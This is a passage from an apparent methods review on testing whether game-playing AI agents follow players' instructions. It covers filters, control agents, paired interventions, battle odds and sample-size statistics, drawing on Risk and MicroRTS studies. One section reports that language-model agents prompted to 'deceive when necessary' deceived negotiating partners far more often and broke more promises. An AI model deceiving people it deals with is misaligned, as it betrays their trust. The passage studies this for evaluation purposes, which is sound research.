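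The combined system won 46.4% of its games against a set of hand-written rules and lost 51.5%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Against a single agent that had learned the whole task, it won 67.0% and lost 19.2%. The researchers measured how often the system won and how human its play seemed, but they did not give it a strategy to follow.

The main advantage for testing intent is that the tester can see what the planner ordered. If the planner orders an attack on Red, it has misunderstood or ignored the person. If it orders a defence of Purple and the troops go elsewhere, the executor is at fault. However, the planner can only order what the executor has learned to do. Hösch and colleagues also suspect that their planner sometimes switched skills too early, leaving the executors in situations they had not trained for.

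### What each approach can promise

| Approach | What it can promise | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | the agent received the instruction | whether it will follow it |
| Filtering moves | no move that fails the predicate, provided there is no fallback | anything that depends on dice, opponents or several moves together |
| Constrained training | more pressure to obey when a success rate is too low | whether the rate reaches the minimum |
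| Seldonian methods | a violation rate within a limit, with a stated probability | games unlike those in the test |
| Planner and executor | a record of what the planner ordered | whether the orders were right and the executor carried them out |

Filtering gives the strongest guarantee, but only for some instructions. After the draft, a filter that blocks every attack on Red can keep an agent out of Red completely. No filter can make the agent capture Green, because the agent may lose the battles. Filters also work poorly for goals such as "fight few battles", where each attack may be reasonable and only the total is too high.

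A filter also changes what the test measures. If an agent told not to attack Red tries to do so every turn and the filter blocks it each time, its compliance rate is perfect even though it never followed the instruction. The tester should record every blocked move and also run the agent without the filter.

For the missing experiment in Risk, prompting a language model is the easiest place to start, because it needs no training and works with a person's own words. For an agent that has learned the game, constrained training seems the best fit, since it can handle both constraints and goals with thresholds. The tester could then check the finished agent on new games, as a Seldonian method would, instead of relying on the success rates from training. If the tester only wants an agent that doesn't attack Red, a filter is the better choice.

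## Checking that the instruction caused the behaviour

Suppose a person tells an agent to defend Purple, and the agent ends every turn with at least seven troops on Purple E. Its compliance rate is 100%. But if it always piles troops on the border facing the strongest enemy, it would have done the same without the instruction. The compliance rate measures only whether the play matched the instruction, so it can't show whether the instruction had any effect.

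An agent that always defends will satisfy a person who asks for a cautious strategy, even if it ignores the instruction, but it will fail anyone who wants to attack. To find out whether an agent responds to instructions, the tester has to compare its play with what it would have done under a different instruction or none.

### Control agents

The simplest comparison is with a win-only agent, which plays to win and receives no stated intent. The tester runs it from the same starting positions and scores it with the same predicates. If the win-only agent avoids attacking Red in 80% of games and the instructed agent does so in 85%, the instruction seems to have added only about five percentage points.

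If the agent is a language model, the win-only agent can be the same model with the person's strategy removed from the prompt. Any extra text might change how the model plays, so a third version is worth running with an irrelevant instruction of similar length, such as a request about how to format its notes.

A trained agent is harder to match with a control. Leenders and colleagues trained one MicroRTS agent with commands and an otherwise similar one only to win. The agent trained with commands built light units against nearly every opponent, while the other varied its army with the opponent. Differences like this may come from the training rather than from any command given in the game. It is cleaner to take one trained agent and change only its input.

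The second control is an agent given the opposite instruction, such as "enter Red as soon as you can". This is most useful when the win-only agent already stays out of Red in nearly every game, because an instruction to stay out can then barely change the agent's behaviour. If the agent stays out of Red even when told to enter, it is probably ignoring instructions about Red.

The opposite instruction should also describe a sensible way to play. "Abandon Purple" is close to an order to lose, so an agent might ignore it even if it follows better instructions. Xu and colleagues found that an agent trained only to win could follow good commands while largely ignoring random ones. "Defend Green instead" would be a fairer contrast. *Fig* (2026), a system that alters games to bring out particular behaviours in AI players, similarly requires every altered game to leave the player a feasible way to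 avoid the behaviour, such as declining a trade. A test about Red should use a position that offers reasonable attacks both on Red and elsewhere.

The third control checks the test itself by running a scripted agent known to comply, such as one that never attacks Red but otherwise plays normally. If this agent scores only 70%, either the predicate is wrong or the dice and opponents sometimes make the instruction impossible to follow. A learned agent that scores 68% would then be nearly matching a fully compliant one. The eight scripted strategies that Dodeja and colleagues wrote could serve as this control. The tester should also script an agent that breaks the instruction, to confirm that the predicate catches it.

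### Paired interventions

Whole games are hard to compare because their positions diverge. By turn five, the instructed agent may have no border with Red while the agent told only to win has two, so they no longer face the same choice.

A paired intervention can test whether the instruction caused the behaviour. The program saves a game partway through and continues it twice from the same state, changing only the instruction. Chance can still make the two continuations differ, but a consistent difference over many pairs suggests that the instruction caused it.

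Testing whether an instruction caused the behaviour takes more than one saved position, because its effect can differ between positions. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) uses a save-and-restore tool for physics puzzles, which continues a saved scene once unchanged and once with an object altered. In one version of a catapult puzzle, removing a deflector made the solution fail, but shrinking a ball did not. In another version, the solution relied on the ball, so it failed when the ball was shrunk but not when the deflector was removed. Similarly, "stay off Red" may change the agent's moves in a position where it was about to attack Red, but not in one where it wasn't. The tester should report results for all the saved positions, including those where nothing changed.

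The saved state also has to include, besides the board, the state of the random number generator, anything the opponents remember and, for a language model, the conversation so far. If the agent wrote "we are avoiding Red" in its notes on turn one, deleting the instruction on turn three does not remove the instruction's influence.

Some programs cannot restore a game exactly. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that needs no saved states. The researchers studied language-model agents that use software tools, for example to handle customers' orders. Each time an agent reached a certain kind of decision, their program chose at random whether to intervene, for example by having the decision reviewed, and then let the agent carry on. In Risk, the program could choose at random at the start of each turn, with equal odds, whether to include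 the person's instruction in the prompt, so an eight-turn game would contain eight randomised decisions.

The method can estimate three different effects:

- giving the instruction on one turn, when later turns remain random
- giving the instruction on one turn and never again
- giving the instruction whenever it is relevant, compared with never giving it

A person who explains a strategy at the start of a game wants to know the effect of giving the agent that instruction on every turn, which is also the hardest effect to estimate. If a fair coin decides whether each turn includes the instruction, only one eight-turn game in 256 would include it on every turn, so Sawarni and colleagues use a statistical model that requires extra assumptions. An agent with a memory may also keep following an instruction from an earlier turn. Paired interventions therefore seem better for strategies that last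 all game, and random assignment for short orders such as "reinforce the border this turn".

### The intervention test in MicroRTS

Leenders and colleagues used paired interventions to test whether five of their MicroRTS agent's 16 commands changed its behaviour. At the end of training, all 16 commands had success rates near or above the 80% target.

The researchers froze the agent and removed the program that normally chose its commands. Every game opened with the same four commands. In some games, once the agent had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one fighting unit, the researchers gave it four reference commands: stop adding workers, build light units, defend, and keep the workers at home. In other games, they replaced one of these reference commands with the command they wanted to test.

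This gave six settings, which the researchers planned to run eight times against each of three opponents. Ten of the 144 planned games ended or stalled before the switch, which left 134. They measured what the units did over roughly the next 300 ticks, instead of checking whether the agent met the command's success criterion.

| Command | What they measured | With reference commands | With the tested command | Difference (95% interval) | Success rate in training |
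|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GROW | workers added | 0.91 | 2.23 | +1.32 (1.00 to 1.68) | 0.82 |
| HEAVY | proportion of new fighting units that were heavy | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 0.75 |
| RANGED | proportion of new fighting units that were ranged | 0.00 | 1.00 | +1.00 (1.00 to 1.00) | 0.80 |
| OFFENSE | army's position, from 0 at its own base to 1 at the enemy's | 0.469 | 0.463 | −0.006 (−0.017 to 0.006) | 0.79 |
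| HARASS | proportion of workers in the enemy's half | 0.109 | 0.088 | −0.021 (−0.067 to 0.023) | 0.79 |

HEAVY and RANGED completely changed which units the agent built. OFFENSE and HARASS had no measurable effect, although their success rates in training were about as high. Even the upper ends of their intervals are close to zero, so any effect that the test was too small to detect is probably small.

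The network has a separate part for army composition, which may explain why the HEAVY and RANGED commands worked so well. GROW had no such part but still led the agent to add more workers, so training taught the agent to follow at least one command without a dedicated part of the network.

The pairs were less closely matched than the design suggests. Against the opponent coacAI, all 40 pairs were identical up to the switch. Against droplet and obiBotKenobi, only one of 67 pairs was, because those opponents behave randomly from the start. This mismatch hardly matters for HEAVY, where the share of heavy units went from none to all, but it makes the smaller differences less certain. All the results also come from a single trained agent.

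### Why the success rates were misleading

Leenders and colleagues give three explanations for how a command can reach its target without doing anything.

The success rate depends on when the agent receives the command. The program issues OFFENSE only once the agent has an army, often when the army would move forward anyway. When the researchers set up mid-game positions with six units, the agent met the criterion for OFFENSE in all eight attempts, but its army advanced just as far under every other military posture command. In the intervention games against coacAI, where the command changed soon after the opening, the agent met the criterion in none of eight attempts.

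The second is that the agent meets some criteria by default. An agent playing to win already defends its base and keeps its workers at home, so it meets the criteria for those behaviours without being commanded to. The criterion for HARASS requires only that some worker stays in the enemy's half for long enough. The agent met it in 15 of 22 attempts, even though the command did not make it send extra workers forward.

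The third possible explanation is that the agent gets too little practice with some commands. A command that changes nothing wins no more games than the default, so the program that chooses commands rarely picks it. Late in training, OFFENSE appeared in only 3% of plans against coacAI, which left few results for adjusting its multiplier. This explanation probably matters less than the other two, because the commands in 40% of training games still came from random schedules.

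The first two explanations also apply to Risk. An agent that starts from the Purple draft cannot attack Red at first, so testing "stay off Red" on the opening turns would repeat the mistake made with OFFENSE. An agent that tends to build strong borders will satisfy "protect Purple" without being told to, as with HARASS.

A success criterion can also understate how well an agent follows an instruction. Against droplet, all the agent's new units were heavy, but it met the criterion for HEAVY in only three of six games because the others ended before it could build enough of them.

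Leenders and colleagues conclude that training should use paired interventions to measure how well an agent follows commands. The multiplier for OFFENSE would then keep rising until the command moved the army. This method would require many more games, because each measurement needs a second run for comparison, but it would reward the agent for responding to a command rather than for happening to satisfy it.

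### When obeying loses the game

Against coacAI, the agent won all eight games when it built light units. Starting from the same positions, it lost all eight when told to build heavy units. The agent did what it was told, but a tester looking only at wins would have concluded that something was wrong with it.

How much an instruction reduced the agent's wins depended on the opponent. With HEAVY, the agent still won all six of its games against droplet. With RANGED, it won all eight against coacAI but only one of eight against obiBotKenobi, which it had beaten in all seven reference games. A tester should therefore play each pair to the end and report the change in wins beside the change in behaviour. The person can then decide whether the strategy is worth the lost wins against that opponent.

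### Changing the prompt in Cooperate to Compete

O'Neill and colleagues ran similar checks with language models in Cooperate to Compete, the Risk variant with secret objectives and private bargaining. They compared whole games from 162 starting positions, not continuations of a saved game. The agents used six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2. In four experiments, the researchers added one to three sentences of advice to one agent's prompt. In a fifth, they stopped the agent from negotiating. Without any of these changes, the agent won 22.2% of games.

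| Change | Behaviour measured | Before | After | Win rate after (p-value) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bargain harder | deals accepted without a counteroffer | 68.5% | 51.5% | 30.9% (0.024) |
| Seek support | promises of troops received per deal | 0.29 | 0.56 | 30.9% (0.041) |
| Deceive when necessary | negotiations that involved deception | 21.1% | 83.0% | 32.7% (0.017) |
| Keep to one partner | opponents approached per game | 1.51 | 1.20 | 16.7% (0.10) |
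| No negotiation | none | – | – | 12.3% (0.013) |

All four prompts clearly changed the behaviour they aimed at, but they also changed other behaviour. Acceptance without a counteroffer fell to 55.2% under the prompt to seek support and to 60.6% under the prompt to deceive. A drop in acceptance therefore shows that the agent responded to its prompt, but gives little indication of which prompt it had. The prompt to bargain harder also raised deception from 21.1% to 30.3% and made the agent keep fewer of its promises. A person who asked only for tougher bargaining might not have wanted either change.

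A tester can detect such side effects by scoring every game for all the behaviours under study, as Leenders and colleagues did within each group of commands. If the agent distinguishes between instructions, each behaviour should change most under the instruction that asks for it. The four prompts in Cooperate to Compete pass this check.

Some of these measurements rely on GPT-5.2, which was also one of the models playing, to judge whether a player had accepted a deal outright and whether it had been deceptive. Besides deceiving more often, an agent told to deceive may write about deception more openly in the private notes that GPT-5.2 read, which would make its deception easier to detect. The share of promises kept offers a partial check, because a program compared the promises with later moves. This share fell from 70.6% to 62.2% under the deception prompt, so the agent's actions changed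 as well as its notes.

Three of the four prompts also helped the agent win, so it had little reason to disobey them. The fourth, which required the agent to return to the same partner every turn "regardless of circumstances", is a better test of obedience because it seems to make winning harder, although the drop in wins was not statistically significant. A fully compliant agent would approach at most one opponent per game, but this one averaged 1.20, so it sometimes approached others. In some of those games, its partner may have been eliminated.

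### What players notice

A tester could also ask people whether an agent seems to be following their instructions. Alrashedy and colleagues did this in Risk with 18 people, using the win-only and opposing versions of their planner as controls. They included the opposing version to check whether people simply like a system that reacts to what they say.

On seven-point scales, participants rated the aligned version above the win-only version by 1.21 points for transparency and 1.83 for usability. Its lead over the opposing version was smaller, at 0.84 and 1.07. It also scored significantly higher than both on trust, as it had on alignment.

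Neither the alignment ratings nor the ratings on the other three measures distinguished ignoring a person's intent from opposing it. If the numbered modes in the results follow the order in the text, the opposing version scored slightly higher on all four. Perhaps its plans seemed more responsive because it had to use what the person said to work against it. A program could probably tell the two apart more easily. If told to stay out of Red, a win-only agent would enter when doing so helped it win, while an opposing agent would enter whenever it could.

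The paper also does not report the order in which participants used the three versions. If everyone began with the aligned version, tiredness or disappointment could have lowered the ratings of the other two, and if everyone finished with it, practice could have raised its ratings. Three versions have six possible orders, so the researchers could have assigned three people to each.

The analysis also treats the 54 ratings on each measure as if they came from 54 people, when 18 participants gave three each. Comparing each person's three ratings with one another would be better, since some people give high marks to everything. Such comparisons are usually more sensitive, so the main result would probably hold. They might also have revealed a difference between the win-only and opposing versions that the published analysis did not show.

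Ratings without any controls are harder still to interpret. Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Command*, tested an assistant for StarCraft II that used language models from 2024 to turn players' spoken instructions into changes of strategy. Twelve people each played three games with it and three without, in a balanced order, against the game's built-in opponent. The ratings run from 1 to 5:

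| Players | Instruction following | Helpfulness | Wins without the assistant | Wins with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 4.1 | 4.7 | 0% | 42% |
| Intermediate | 4.4 | 4.2 | 58% | 75% |
| Expert | 2.8 | 3.1 | 100% | 100% |

The experts won every game but gave the lowest ratings for helpfulness, so winning cannot fully explain the ratings. Novices may have rated the assistant highly because it helped them win, while experts may have given more demanding instructions or noticed mistakes more quickly. With four people in each group, these explanations are guesses.

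It is also unclear who rated instruction following. According to the description of the method, the research team did, but the results describe the scores as the players' own. Ma and colleagues did not test a version that ignored instructions, so we cannot tell whether 4.1 is a good score. Novices who were glad of the help might have given a 3.5 to a capable assistant that ignored their instructions.

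### A worked test of one instruction

Suppose a person tells an agent, "Do not attack Red before turn five." A suitable position for testing this would be the start of turn three, with eight of the agent's troops on Green D. Grey has two troops on Red A, and black has two on a neighbouring Green territory. The agent could reasonably attack either of them. The test could then run as follows:

1. **Write and check the predicate.** The agent passes if it starts no attack on a Red territory during turns three and four. A scripted agent that never attacks Red should pass every time, and one that always attacks Red should fail every time.
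2. **Save the positions.** The tester collects 20 positions of this kind from games between win-only agents, before running any instructed agent. The tester keeps every suitable position, whatever happened next in the original game. Keeping only those where the agent attacked Red would include some attacks it made by chance, and a rerun would then show fewer attacks even without an instruction.
3. **Run the versions.** From each position, the agent plays once with no instruction, once with the person's instruction and once with "attack Red before turn five". The model version, settings, random seed and summary of earlier turns stay the same.
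4. **Measure chance.** The agent plays each position again with no instruction and a new seed. The difference between the two uninstructed runs shows how much its play varies anyway.
5. **Play on.** Each game continues to the end, so that the tester can compare wins.

The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Positions in which the agent attacked Red, out of 20 |
|---|---|
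| No instruction | 12 |
| No instruction, second run | 11 |
| "Do not attack Red before turn five" | 3 |
| "Attack Red before turn five" | 18 |

The agent complied with the person's instruction in 17 of 20 positions, or 85%. Without the instruction, it would have passed the same check in eight positions, or 40%. The effect of the instruction is

17/20 − 8/20 = 9/20 = 45 percentage points

The tester should also look at the individual pairs, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in the totals. For example, the net drop of nine attacks on Red could come from ten positions where the agent attacked only without the instruction and one where it attacked only with it. The two uninstructed runs differed by only one attack overall, but the tester should count how many individual positions changed between them too.

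If the uninstructed agent had attacked Red in only three positions, the instructed agent's compliance rate would still be 85%, but the instruction would have had no overall effect. Testing the opposite instruction would help explain why. If the number of attacks rose to 18, the agent can respond to instructions about Red, and the original instruction matched what it usually does. If the number stayed at three, the agent was probably ignoring both instructions.

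The tester should also count attacks on Black. If the instructed agent attacked Black at least as often as before, it probably understood that only Red was off limits. If it stopped attacking Black too, it may have taken the instruction as a reason to be cautious everywhere, and its compliance rate would still be 85%.

Twenty positions are enough to illustrate the method, but the number a real test needs depends on how much the dice affect the results and how large an effect the tester wants to detect.

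## Dealing with dice, opponents and small numbers of games

Whether an agent manages to do what a person asked depends partly on the dice and the other players. In a test of a few dozen games, luck with either can be mistaken for obedience or disobedience.

### The odds of a battle

In most large battles, the attacker rolls three dice and the defender rolls two. Five dice can land in 6⁵ = 7,776 equally likely ways, so the tester can find the odds by counting.

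Let h be the defender's higher die and l the lower one. The defender wins ties, so the attacker loses two troops when all three attacking dice are at most h and at least two of them are at most l. This happens in

l³ + 3l²(h − l)

of the 216 possible attacking rolls. The first term counts rolls in which all three dice are at most l, and the second counts rolls in which exactly two are.

If the defender rolls 5 and 3, the attacker loses two troops in 27 + 54 = 81 rolls. The defender loses two when the highest attacking die beats the 5 and the second-highest beats the 3, which happens in 64 rolls. Each side loses one troop in the other 71. Doing the same for all 36 defending rolls gives these totals:

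| Defender's lower die | Defender loses two | Each loses one | Attacker loses two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,420 | 855 | 101 |
| 2 | 880 | 752 | 312 |
| 3 | 432 | 567 | 513 |
| 4 | 142 | 330 | 608 |
| 5 | 16 | 107 | 525 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 216 |
| **Total** | **2,890** | **2,611** | **2,275** |
| **Share of 7,776** | **37.2%** | **33.6%** | **29.3%** |

*Taking the risk out of RISK* (Hendel, Hoffman and colleagues, 2015) gives the same totals. A 1997 analysis had put the chance of each side losing one troop at about 50%, because it wrongly treated the two dice comparisons as independent. If the defender's lower die is high, the other die must be at least as high, so the two results are linked.

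### Scoring choices as well as outcomes

A whole battle repeats these rolls, with fewer dice as the armies shrink. Suppose a person asks an agent to capture Green B, which four troops defend. A careful agent gathers eight troops before attacking. One has to stay behind, so seven can fight, and they win 83.4% of the time. A careless agent attacks with four troops, three of which can fight, and wins 31.5% of the time.

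If the tester plays one game with each agent and checks only who ends up with Green B, the careful agent does better in 0.834 × 0.685 = 57% of comparisons. In the other 43%, the two agents get the same result or the careless one does better.

A defence can also fail because of the dice. An agent told to keep seven troops on Purple E may do so every turn, but an army of eight attacking from Red would still take the territory about 54% of the time.

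The tester can reduce this noise by scoring each attack on its chance of success at launch. The careful agent then scores 0.834 whether or not it wins. This works especially well in the 2023 simulator, where battles continue until one side has lost, so the agent makes no further choices once a battle begins.

The odds also help in writing predicates. Having more troops than the defender is not always enough to satisfy an instruction such as "only attack when you are likely to win", because five troops attacking four win only 48% of the time. Hendel and colleagues suggest that an attacker needs 86% of the defender's number plus two for a better than even chance, which means six troops against four. A small proportional advantage matters much more in large battles. By their slightly simplified calculation, 10 attackers beat 9 defenders 51% of the time, while 100 beat 90 about 92% of the time.

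Scoring choices has its own weakness, because someone has to decide what counts as a reasonable attempt. A person who is losing may want a gamble that would be reckless earlier in the game. The odds of one battle also don't account for what happens next, so an agent could choose an attack with good odds and leave its own border empty. The tester should therefore report the outcome alongside the choice. If an agent's attempts are scored as reasonable in many games but it rarely achieves what the person asked for, the measure of a reasonable attempt is probably wrong.

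### What several opponents add

An agent's results depend on its opponents. Leenders and colleagues tested their command-trained MicroRTS agent against 12 opponents, with 100 games against each. It won about 93% or more of its games against 11 of them but only 34% against the strongest. Its average win rate is 92% with that opponent included and 98% without it.

In a game with three or more players, a player who can no longer win may still decide who does. *Visualising Multiplayer Game Spaces* (2022) calls this "kingmaking". Suppose the agent and black are equally strong, and another player, grey, has a few troops left between them. If grey uses those troops to attack the agent, black probably wins. The agent's win rate then partly reflects which player grey prefers to attack.

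An agent with no hope of winning can also be the kingmaker. If a person told it to deal with black first, it may keep attacking black and let grey win. The tester should still score this as following the instruction.

Giving credit for finishing above some opponents can make game results less dependent on a kingmaker. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogames* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores each player by the share of opponents it outranks, so finishing second of four is worth two-thirds. This uses more information from each game than recording a win or loss. In Risk, however, an agent playing only to win may take risks that lose it second place, so the tester should use this score alongside the win rate.

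Opponents can also make a constraint impossible to meet. The tester should decide how to score such cases before seeing any games:

| Instruction | What an opponent does | How to score it |
|---|---|---|
| Deal with black first | Grey eliminates black on turn three | Score the agent's choice of targets up to turn three, then stop |
| Take Green by turn five | Black fills Green with troops | Score the attempts, and count separately the turns on which no attack had a realistic chance |
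| Keep seven troops on Purple E | Grey captures Purple E | Score the troops the agent left there at the end of its last turn |
| Keep troops on Purple | Grey and black together drive the agent out | Record the loss, and check whether a compliant agent could have held on |

For the last case, the tester can return to an earlier saved position and have a scripted agent that follows the instruction play on from there many times with new dice rolls. If the scripted agent also loses Purple nearly every time, the learned agent probably had little chance. If it usually holds Purple, the learned agent's choices are the more likely cause of the loss. Replaying only from the turn before the loss could wrongly excuse the learned agent for weakening its border several turns earlier.

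### Two series of 32 games

Ekne's first series, from May 2026, is the clearest example in Risk of how much 32 games can establish. Four language models played against each other in two blocks of 16 games, each handling its own planning and moves. Gemini 3.1 Pro won ten games in each block.

In the second series, four models wrote the plans, but a cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried out all of them.

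| Model | Wins when playing alone | Wins as planner with a shared executor |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20 | 8 |
| GPT-5.1 (first series), GPT-5.5 (second) | 6 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | 10 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 2 | 6 |

The first result is strong evidence that the four players were not equal. If they had been, the probability of a split at least this uneven (the p-value) would have been about 0.000015.

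The result is less informative about how large Gemini's advantage was. For a win rate p in n games, a common 95% interval, called the Wilson interval, is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where z = 1.96. With p = 20/32 and n = 32, it runs from about 45% to 77%. Gemini was clearly above the even share of 25%, but it could have been winning just under half its games or more than three-quarters.

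The series is also weak evidence for the ranking of the other three. They won 6, 4 and 2 games, and three equally strong players would split 12 wins at least that unevenly about 42% of the time.

In the second series, the p-value was 0.82, meaning that four equal planners would produce a split at least as uneven as 10, 8, 8 and 6 about 82% of the time. This is not the probability that the planners are equal. The results are also compatible with considerable differences between them. The 95% interval for Claude's win rate runs from 18% to 49%, and Kimi's runs from 9% to 35%. If the true rates were 40%, 25%, 20% and 15%, a standard test on 32 games would fail to detect the difference more than half the time.

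To show that players are nearly equal, a tester has to choose the largest difference that wouldn't matter and then show that the true difference is smaller. Xu (2026), in *Text Is the Bottleneck*, did this for four-player mahjong. An average finishing place of 2.5 would mean the agent was as good as its opponents, and Xu chose a margin of 0.10 places on either side before reading the results. Over 1,000 games, the agent's average was 2.51, with a 95% interval from 2.46 to 2.57, which is inside the margin.

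In a smaller comparison, Xu had two language models play 100 matched games and found an average difference of 0.02 places, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.26. Xu therefore describes the difference as "undetectable, not zero". Ekne's results for the planners likewise do not rule out a difference. It would take about 160 games to have an 80% chance of showing that even one planner's win rate was within ten percentage points of 25%, assuming its true rate was exactly 25%.

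Ekne concludes that much of the difference in the first series came from the whole system, not from planning alone. Gemini's fall from 20 wins to 8 gives this some support, since it is unlikely to be luck. But the second series also replaced GPT-5.1 with GPT-5.5, so the executor was not the only change. The results suggest that execution matters a lot, but they don't show that the models plan equally well.

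In a third experiment of only 15 games, Gemini 3.1 Pro planning for Gemini 3 Flash won eight, Gemini 3.1 Pro alone won four, and Flash alone won three. Three equally strong players would produce a split at least this uneven about 35% of the time, so these games don't show that the combination is the strongest. It may still be a sensible choice for a cheap test agent, because it cost less than half as much to run as Gemini 3.1 Pro alone.

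### How many games a claim about compliance needs

As the Seldonian example showed, 29 games without a violation are enough to rule out a violation rate of 10%. The same calculation works for other rates. An agent with a true violation rate of v gets through n games without a violation with probability (1 − v)ⁿ, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest rate that the games leave plausible at 95% confidence:

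v = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 30 games, v is 9.5%. Ruling out a rate of 1% or more takes 299 games without a violation. The number rises quickly if the tester wants to allow for even one:

| Violation rate to rule out | Games needed with no violations | Games needed with one violation |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |

The tester has to choose the number of games and the number of violations allowed before the test starts. Someone who plans for 299 games, sees one violation and then extends the test to 473 has had two chances to pass, so the result no longer carries 95% confidence.

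These figures count only games in which the agent had a chance to break the instruction. If it gets near Red in half its games, getting 299 such games takes about 598 in total. Starting from saved positions near Red would require fewer games, but the result would apply to those positions, not to ordinary games.

Running hundreds of games can be affordable. In Ekne's 15-game experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost an estimated $6.28, or about 42 cents a game. At that rate, 299 games would cost about $125 for one such agent, plus the cost of its opponents.

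The number of games needed to show that an instruction changed an agent's behaviour depends heavily on the size of the change. Suppose the agent avoids attacking Red in 40% of games without the instruction and 85% with it. Fewer than 20 games in each condition would usually be enough to detect the difference. If the rates were 80% and 85%, the tester would need about 900 games in each condition for an 80% chance of detecting it.

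Testing many instructions creates another problem, because some will appear to have an effect by luck. Zhang and colleagues compared how well models played under two harnesses, the software through which a model receives the game and makes its moves. In the board game Splendor, Qwen3.8-Max did better under one harness in all six matched scenarios. The p-value was 0.031, the lowest that six pairs can give on the test they used, but it rose to 0.125 after they corrected for making four comparisons. They reasonably treat the result as a reason to repeat the experiment. A tester with six pairs and a dozen instructions would need an even larger correction.

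### Why turns are not separate tests

A tester might try to get a larger sample by counting turns instead of games. Thirty games of eight turns each give 240 turns. If the agent never breaks the rule, the formula above gives an upper limit of 1.2% per turn, compared with 9.5% per game.

Counting the 240 turns as separate observations would be valid only if they were independent. Turns in one game share the same opponents, starting position and earlier decisions. A language model may also keep following its own notes from the first turn. The 240 turns could then reflect only 30 decisions about whether to follow the strategy, one per game.

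If r is the correlation between turns in the same game, and every game has m turns, the number of independent turns that would give equally precise results is roughly

total turns ÷ [1 + (m − 1)r]

With 240 turns, m = 8 and r = 0.5, this is 240 ÷ 4.5, or about 53.

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) reports 20 lost games of Connect Four in which an agent had missed an immediate win, and shows that the right move would have won each game. But all 20 misses came from the same board position, so they were evidence about only one situation.

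The simplest approach is to give each game one score, such as whether the agent met every constraint. A tester who scores individual turns should still treat each game as a unit when calculating uncertainty. One method, the bootstrap, draws whole games at random from the results, with replacement, until it has as many as the original test. It then calculates the score, repeats the process thousands of times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the scores.

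Zhang and colleagues did this with 5,000 draws for each game in their study. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 75.6% under one harness and 75.4% under another, and the interval for the difference ran from −8.6 to 9.3 percentage points. Although the scores are nearly equal, either harness could plausibly be several points better.

### Making the comparison fairer and less noisy

The order of play can help or hurt an agent, so it should take every seat equally often. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (2026) kept the lower-level agent in the same seat throughout its comparisons, and acknowledges that its results cannot separate differences between agents from the effect of the seat. In Risk, if players only rotate seats, the same player always moves just before the agent, so a three-player test needs all six orders of play to balance this too. Rules can also make the seats more equal,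 which is why O'Neill and colleagues ban attacks on each player's first turn.

**Sharing starting positions.** Some positions are much easier than others, so each version of an agent should play from the same set. O'Neill and colleagues did this and used statistical tests for matched results. They also increased the number of positions from 82 to 162 for their prompt experiments so they could detect smaller effects. The paired interventions described earlier apply the same idea to a saved game.

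*Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes matches that are replayed with the same random seed but the players' order swapped, so that both players get the same luck from each seat. If σ² is the variance of each agent's score and r is the correlation between their scores created by the shared luck, the variance of the difference between the scores is 2σ²(1 − r). With r = 0.5, the tester needs half as many games as with independent dice.

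If two agents in separate games of Risk take their dice rolls from the same list, an extra attack by one agent shifts every later roll in its game by at least one place. The program should instead assign rolls to a label, such as "turn four, second attack". Even then, the games may soon differ so much that the same roll helps one agent and is irrelevant to the other. Shared dice are therefore most useful for tests that last a turn or two.

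Games that share a seed are also correlated. Xu played each of 250 seeds from all four seats, for a total of 1,000 games, but treated the four games from each seed as one unit when calculating uncertainty.

An agent should face cautious, aggressive and unpredictable opponents, and the tester should report its compliance against each. An agent told not to attack Red may comply only because its usual opponents defend Red well. Averaging over opponents would hide this, and adding more games against the same opponents would make the misleading average look more certain.

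**Playing more games where the answer is unclear.** Plomecka and colleagues schedule fewer further games between two models once they are more than 95% confident which is stronger. They use this confidence figure only for scheduling. Over ten games, this saved about 62% of the planned matches. A tester could similarly stop testing instructions that obviously work. But checking the results repeatedly and stopping when they look good makes false positives more common, so the final claim should come from new games, with their number fixed beforehand.

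### Repeating the training

What an agent learns through reinforcement learning depends partly on chance events during training, so two agents with the same design and rewards can learn different habits. Running more games with one agent gives no information about the other's habits.

Luan and colleagues tested whether adding a reward based on a language model's judgments improved a Connect Four agent. In their first three pairs of training runs, the added reward lowered the win rate by 5.6 percentage points on average, but the whole loss came from one pair. They then trained seven more pairs. The effect was positive in two, negative in two and zero in three, and ranged from −17 to +17 points. A researcher with only one pair could have concluded that the reward was very helpful, very harmful or useless, no matter how many games the agents played.

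The same could happen with a reward for following instructions. Suppose agents from different training runs have compliance rates that average 85%, with a standard deviation of ten points between runs. A tester who can afford 300 games could spend them all on one agent or play 30 with each of ten. The standard error of the estimated average is

√[0.10² ÷ runs + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ total games]

The error is 10.2 points with one agent and 3.8 with ten. Training ten agents takes more computing, but with only one, even a million games would leave an error of ten points. The extra training runs are necessary for a claim about the training method. A tester who cares only about one finished agent does not need them, since 300 games are enough to measure that agent well.

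A prompted language model leaves the tester no training to repeat, but the model's answers can vary between runs and with small changes in the prompt. *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) cites evidence that about five repetitions make scores on question-answering tests much more stable, and argues that games need more because the opponents' choices add noise. The tester should also try several equivalent wordings of the person's instruction. If the agent obeys "do not attack Red" but attacks Red when told "leave Red alone", 300 games with the first wording would not reveal the problem.

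## What a failure or a pass shows

When a program reports that an agent broke a constraint, the agent may not be at fault. The error could be in the person's words, the translation or the program. The agent may also have had no way to comply, or have tried to comply and played badly. A tester needs to rule out these explanations before concluding that the agent could have followed the instruction and did not.

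### An order for tracing a failure

| Possible cause | Check | Sign that this is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The person's words were unclear | Show the person the position before the disputed move, without the result, and ask what the instruction required | The answer adds something that the original words left out |
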